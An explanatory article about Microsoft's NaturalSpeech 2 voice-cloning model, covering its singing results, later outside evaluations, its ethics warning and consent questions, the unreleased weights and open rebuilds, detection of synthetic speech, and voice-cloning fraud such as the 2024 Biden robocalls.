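The new element is the voice sample, which can be singing or ordinary speech. The model can therefore produce a singing voice from a recording of someone talking, which Shen and colleagues call "truly zero-shot singing synthesis". To do this, it must infer how the voice would sound on long, high or low notes that never occur in the sample.

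The only evidence that the singing method works is a set of audio clips of one song, "Yesterday Once More", on the demo page from Shen and colleagues. The paper gives no listening scores or similarity ratings for the singing and doesn't compare it with another singing system. Readers therefore can't tell how often the method succeeds, or whether speech prompts work as well as sung ones. The researchers also didn't test whether the model could sing from a written score, without a performance to copy.

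Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the singing is not as good as the speech. They blame the small amount of data and the difficulty of extracting a clean voice from a commercial recording. They used 1,000 denoising steps for singing, so at the speed measured for speech, each second of song would take about 2.4 seconds to generate.

### NaturalSpeech 3 and later systems

A year after the first NaturalSpeech 2 preprint, Ju and colleagues tested the model again, comparing it with its successor. They used LibriSpeech again, with 12 judges for both naturalness and similarity. This time the successor is the CMOS baseline, set at zero. The automatic similarity score compares each clip with the original prompt, and the word error rates come from 1,205 utterances.

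| System | CMOS | SMOS | Automatic similarity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | +0.08 | 3.85 | 0.68 | 2.14% |
| NaturalSpeech 3 | 0.00 | 4.01 | 0.67 | 2.41% |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | −0.18 | 3.65 | 0.55 | 2.60% |
| Voicebox | −0.23 | 3.69 | 0.64 | – |
| VALL-E (rebuilt) | −0.60 | 3.46 | 0.47 | 6.22% |

In the test by Ju and colleagues, NaturalSpeech 2 scored 0.26 below the human recordings on CMOS, compared with 0.04 below in the earlier test. The judges may not have compared the model with the recordings directly, and CMOS gaps don't always add up. Ju and colleagues also list different training data for NaturalSpeech 2 than its own paper does, so they may have tested another version. Still, their result weakens the earlier finding that the model matched real speech. The judges rated Voicebox about as good as NaturalSpeech 2, and Voicebox scored clearly higher on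 automatically measured similarity.

NaturalSpeech 3, the successor to NaturalSpeech 2, scored 4.01 for similarity, higher than the 3.85 for real recordings. The higher score may partly reflect how closely a clone can copy the prompt clip, since a person's delivery varies from one sentence to the next. NaturalSpeech 3 was also slightly faster than NaturalSpeech 2, with a real-time factor of 0.296.

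The largest difference was in emotion. Ju and colleagues used recordings of actors speaking in eight emotions and checked which of an actor's real recordings each synthetic clip most resembled. NaturalSpeech 2's clips matched the right emotion 25% of the time, compared with 52% for NaturalSpeech 3. The 25% score was the lowest of the seven systems and twice the rate expected by chance.

All these figures come from teams testing their own models. In an outside comparison, Minixhofer and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested 20 openly available voice-cloning systems from 2022 to 2024, using noisy recordings, YouTube videos and children's speech as well as clean audiobooks. The two best systems for similarity, MaskGCT and E2-TTS, scored 4.39 and 4.37, and real recordings scored 4.37. When listeners rated the naturalness of clips in isolation, the best system, E2-TTS, scored 3.41,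 against 3.70 for the recordings. In side-by-side comparisons, a system called Vevo scored 0.08 above the recordings, well within the margin of error, and every other system scored below them. Based on their own tests, developers had claimed that seven of the 20 systems equalled or beat human recordings. The study also includes a low-scoring entry named NaturalSpeech2, but this is presumably an outside rebuild, so its score is not evidence of the quality of Microsoft's model.

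By 2025, the best open systems could match an unfamiliar voice about as closely as another recording of the same person does. Results for particular groups of speakers are less even. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, tested MaskGCT and another leading system, F5-TTS, on two Scottish and two Australian voices, with judges from the same region as each speaker. Similarity ratings ranged from 3.1 to 3.6 for the Australians but only 2.2 to 2.7 for the Scots. Four voices are a small sample, and the two regions had different judges. But a poorly imitated accent is obvious to people who share that accent, while judges from elsewhere could easily miss the flaw.

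*No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of queer and transgender voices, found that the results also depended on the system. Across six systems and two groups of speakers, average similarity ratings ranged from about 40 to 75. Three systems did significantly better with one group, two did better with the other, and one showed no significant difference.

Speakers are harder to fool with clones of their own voices. Zhong and colleagues cite a study in which people distinguished real recordings of their own voice from clones with 87% accuracy, mainly by accent and prosody.

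## The misuse warning, the unreleased model and voice-cloning fraud

In the April 2023 version of their paper, Shen and colleagues warned that people could misuse NaturalSpeech 2 for "speaker mimicking and voice spoofing". They urged other practitioners not to abuse the technology and to build tools that detect synthetic speech. They also cited Microsoft's AI principles, the company's general commitments on responsible AI.

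By 30 May the researchers had rewritten the warning. The new version mentions the dangers of fooling a voice-identification system and impersonating a specific person. The researchers say their experiments assumed that the user agrees to be the target speaker. They add that anyone who applies the model to unfamiliar speakers in the real world should have a procedure to confirm that each speaker agrees to the cloning and a model that detects synthetic speech.

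Instead of relying on users' goodwill, as the April warning did, the May warning sets two conditions for anyone who uses the model. The conditions are loose, though. Shen and colleagues don't explain how to check a speaker's approval or how accurate the detector should be, and their paper describes neither safeguard. They also dropped the reference to Microsoft's principles, which was the only mention of a commitment by the company.

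Very little of the May wording is specific to NaturalSpeech 2. The phrase about "spoofing voice identification" also appears in the VALL-E paper, as quoted in AI Business' January 2023 news report *Microsoft’s VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio*. The sentences on consent and detection match the ethics statement on VALL-E's page in Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* almost word for word. The page is undated, so either team may have written those sentences first.

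The VALL-E page also has a link for reporting abuse and a caution that the likeness depends on the length and quality of the voice sample. The NaturalSpeech 2 demo page repeats the May statement by Shen and colleagues but has neither the link nor the caution. Large companies normally share statements between projects, but the reuse makes this statement weak evidence of how closely anyone examined the risks of this model.

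### Whose consent?

The assumption that "the user" agrees to be the target speaker makes sense when people clone their own voices. In the experiments, though, the researchers were the users, and the target speakers were strangers from public collections of recordings.

Some of those strangers had agreed to cloning more clearly than others. The VCTK speakers contributed to a collection whose name stands for "voice cloning toolkit". The LibriVox readers, who supplied the training data and the LibriSpeech test voices, are volunteers who put their audiobooks in the public domain. This allows almost any use of the recordings, but readers who made them years before three-second cloning existed are unlikely to have had it in mind.

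Shen and colleagues do not mention getting permission from the singers or record companies whose songs they collected from the web. Their assumption of consent covers only the person whose voice the model imitates, not the people whose voices were used to train it.

### What Microsoft published and what it kept

Microsoft published the paper and a set of audio samples, but not the code or the weights, which are the trained model's parameters. The paper directs readers only to the samples, and the demo page is labelled "for research demonstration purposes only". Microsoft does not give a reason in either place for keeping the model private, or announce a decision to do so.

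Concern about misuse is one possible reason, since the researchers knew of the risk. But Microsoft also sells speech synthesis through Azure and may not have wanted to give a strong model away. Training used an internal tool to align text with audio, which would have complicated a full release of the code. Songs collected from the web could also have created copyright problems. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered, if any did.

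The first VALL-E stayed private too. AI Business reported at the time that Microsoft had released no code, possibly because of the risk of misuse. Microsoft was more explicit about VALL-E 2 in 2024. In *VALL-E Family*, the company calls it "purely a research project" and says that it has no plans to put the model in a product or give the public more access.

The Decoder reported this under the heading "No release due to high risk of misuse". That goes slightly beyond Microsoft's statement, which mentions the lack of plans and the risks in the same paragraph but doesn't say that one caused the other. The inference is reasonable, but Microsoft used the same sentences for MELLE, another speech model, so they look like standard wording. NaturalSpeech 2 has no statement about plans, so the evidence that safety concerns kept it private is even weaker.

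### Outside versions

The NaturalSpeech 2 paper gives the equations, layer sizes and training settings, and outside developers used them to build their own versions. The best known comes from Amphion, an open-source toolkit for generating speech, music and other audio (*Amphion*, 2023). The Amphion team uploaded a trained model, *naturalspeech2_libritts*, around January 2024, about nine months after the first NaturalSpeech 2 preprint.

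The model has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Amphion also offered an online demo. Amphion's instructions explain how to download the model and generate speech, and they include no step for checking the speaker's consent.

Amphion trained this version on about 585 hours of audiobook speech, roughly one seventy-fifth of the 44,000 hours used for the original. The developers warn users about the difference, although they give the original figure as 55,000 hours.

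An independent listening test by Minixhofer and colleagues suggests that a rebuild can lose much of the original model's quality. Its NaturalSpeech2 entry, which may have been Amphion's version, scored only 2.05 out of 5 for naturalness. The entry's similarity score of 2.06 was the lowest of the 20 systems.

An outside version of VALL-E did much better in the same study, scoring 2.90 for naturalness and 3.43 for similarity. Shen and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the two designs, probably because the quality of a rebuild depends heavily on its training data and the skill of its builders. The low scores of the NaturalSpeech 2 rebuild still matter for misuse, because a would-be impostor could download only that weaker version.

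One capable person can build such a version without great expense, but matching the original's scale takes far more data and hardware. A developer known as lifeiteng trained a copy of VALL-E on 560 hours of speech with a single graphics card. Microsoft had used 60,000 hours and 16 processors of a more specialised type.

### Can software detect the output?

Shen and colleagues wanted a detector to accompany any real-world use. In *DFADD*, Du, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested how well existing detectors handle speech from newer systems, including a third-party version of NaturalSpeech 2. They used three diffusion systems and two flow-matching systems to generate 163,500 fake clips in the voices of VCTK's 109 speakers.

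Their NaturalSpeech 2 model came from a developer called CODEJIN, who had trained it on VCTK. The training data probably included many of the test speakers, so this was an easier task than cloning a voice the model had not been trained on.

The researchers measured the equal error rate. A detector scores each clip, and the tester sets the cut-off so that the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. That share is the equal error rate. A perfect detector has a rate of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

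Detectors trained on ASVspoof, a standard collection of mostly older fakes, typically had error rates above 30% on the new clips. Training on newer fakes helped a lot. Detectors trained on either of the flow-matching systems made almost no errors on the NaturalSpeech 2 clips, even though their training included no clips from that system. The test clips came from only two speakers, but the result suggests that a defender doesn't always need samples from the exact model an attacker uses.

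Du and colleagues then tried a harder test, using clips from the demo pages of six other systems. One was NaturalSpeech 3, so this part of the study included audio made by Microsoft's own researchers. The table gives the equal error rates for one type of detector, trained in six different ways:

| Fakes used to train the detector | NaturalSpeech 3 clips | Average for all six systems |
|---|---|---|
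| ASVspoof | 25.5% | 43.9% |
| Grad-TTS | 31.6% | 46.3% |
| NaturalSpeech 2 (outside version) | 59.7% | 41.0% |
| StyleTTS 2 | 62.3% | 34.7% |
| Matcha-TTS | 18.4% | 24.7% |
| PFlow-TTS | 24.5% | 23.2% |

Training on the outside rebuild of NaturalSpeech 2 made the detector worse than chance at spotting NaturalSpeech 3. The exact figure means little because the two models differ in design and a demo page has few clips, but the rebuild was clearly a poor guide to the newer Microsoft system. Even the best detector in the table was wrong nearly a quarter of the time on average, which is too often for a bank or phone company to rely on it alone.

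### Voice-cloning fraud

People don't do much better than that. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they recognised the clones as fake only about 60% of the time. These listeners knew they were in an experiment, whereas someone who gets an alarming call that seems to be from a relative has less reason to be suspicious and less time to think.

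In one of the best-documented cases of impersonation, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* uses these calls as its example of the technology's dangers. The Federal Communications Commission later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Paul Carpenter, a magician Kramer had paid to make the recording, told NBC News that he made it with the commercial service ElevenLabs in under 20 minutes.

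The scale of financial fraud is harder to establish. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That figure excludes unreported losses and covers every kind of impersonation, including emails from fake companies and calls from people using their own voices to pose as officials. It indicates how lucrative impersonation is, but not how much of the money went to people using cloned voices.

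No known fraud involves NaturalSpeech 2 or a version built outside Microsoft. This would be expected if Microsoft's model never left the company and the public copies were poor. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that none occurred, because victims rarely have a recording of the call, and even with one it can be difficult to tell which model produced the voice.

### Did keeping it private help?

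The case for withholding the weights is that anyone who wanted to misuse the model had to rebuild it or settle for a weaker copy. If Microsoft had released them, anyone with a suitable graphics card could have run the full model straight away. Most fraudsters want something that works immediately, so even a modest obstacle would put many of them off. A company can also release a model later if the risk turns out to be small, but it can't take back weights people have already downloaded.

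But fraudsters could use another tool, as the man who made the Biden recording did. YourTTS already had public code and weights when Shen and colleagues compared it with NaturalSpeech 2, although it was noticeably worse. By the end of 2024, the best open systems in the study by Minixhofer and colleagues matched voices about as well as real recordings did. Withholding NaturalSpeech 2 therefore kept that level of quality from the public for about 20 months at most, if at all, and commercial services were available throughout.

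Twenty months may still be useful if banks and phone companies spend them preparing. But they can prepare better if researchers have good examples of what is coming, and the detection results above suggest that a rebuilt model doesn't always provide them. Outside researchers also couldn't check Microsoft's quality claims on the original system. People losing their ability to speak, who could benefit greatly from a copy of their own voice, had no access to the system either.

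Microsoft could have met some of these objections without releasing the model. A large set of generated clips, labelled as synthetic and made with the speakers' consent, would have given detector developers much more to work with than a demo page. It would have been little use to a fraudster, who needs new sentences in a particular victim's voice. Supervised access would also have helped outside researchers check the quality claims. The argument for keeping the weights private is reasonable, even if the benefit was probably small, so the strongest criticism of Microsoft is that it shared so little with defenders.

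### Consent checks and Microsoft's later models

The speaker-approval protocol that Shen and colleagues called for is technically feasible. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has built a basic demonstration of a "voice consent gate". The system clones a voice only after the speaker has explicitly said they agree.

This kind of check has to confirm that the consent is genuine, since an impostor could play back an old recording or fake the statement with another cloning tool. It works best when the model runs on a server the provider controls, because a determined user who can download the code and weights can remove the check.

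In August 2025, Microsoft openly released the code and weights for VibeVoice, a model that generates long recordings with several speakers, such as podcasts. In September it removed the text-to-speech code, saying that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. Others had already made copies, which Microsoft could not recall.

Microsoft restricts access to voice cloning in MAI-Voice-2, a 2026 model, and requires recorded consent from the speaker. This is close to the first condition that Shen and colleagues set in May 2023, but it protects people only from misuse of Microsoft's own service.
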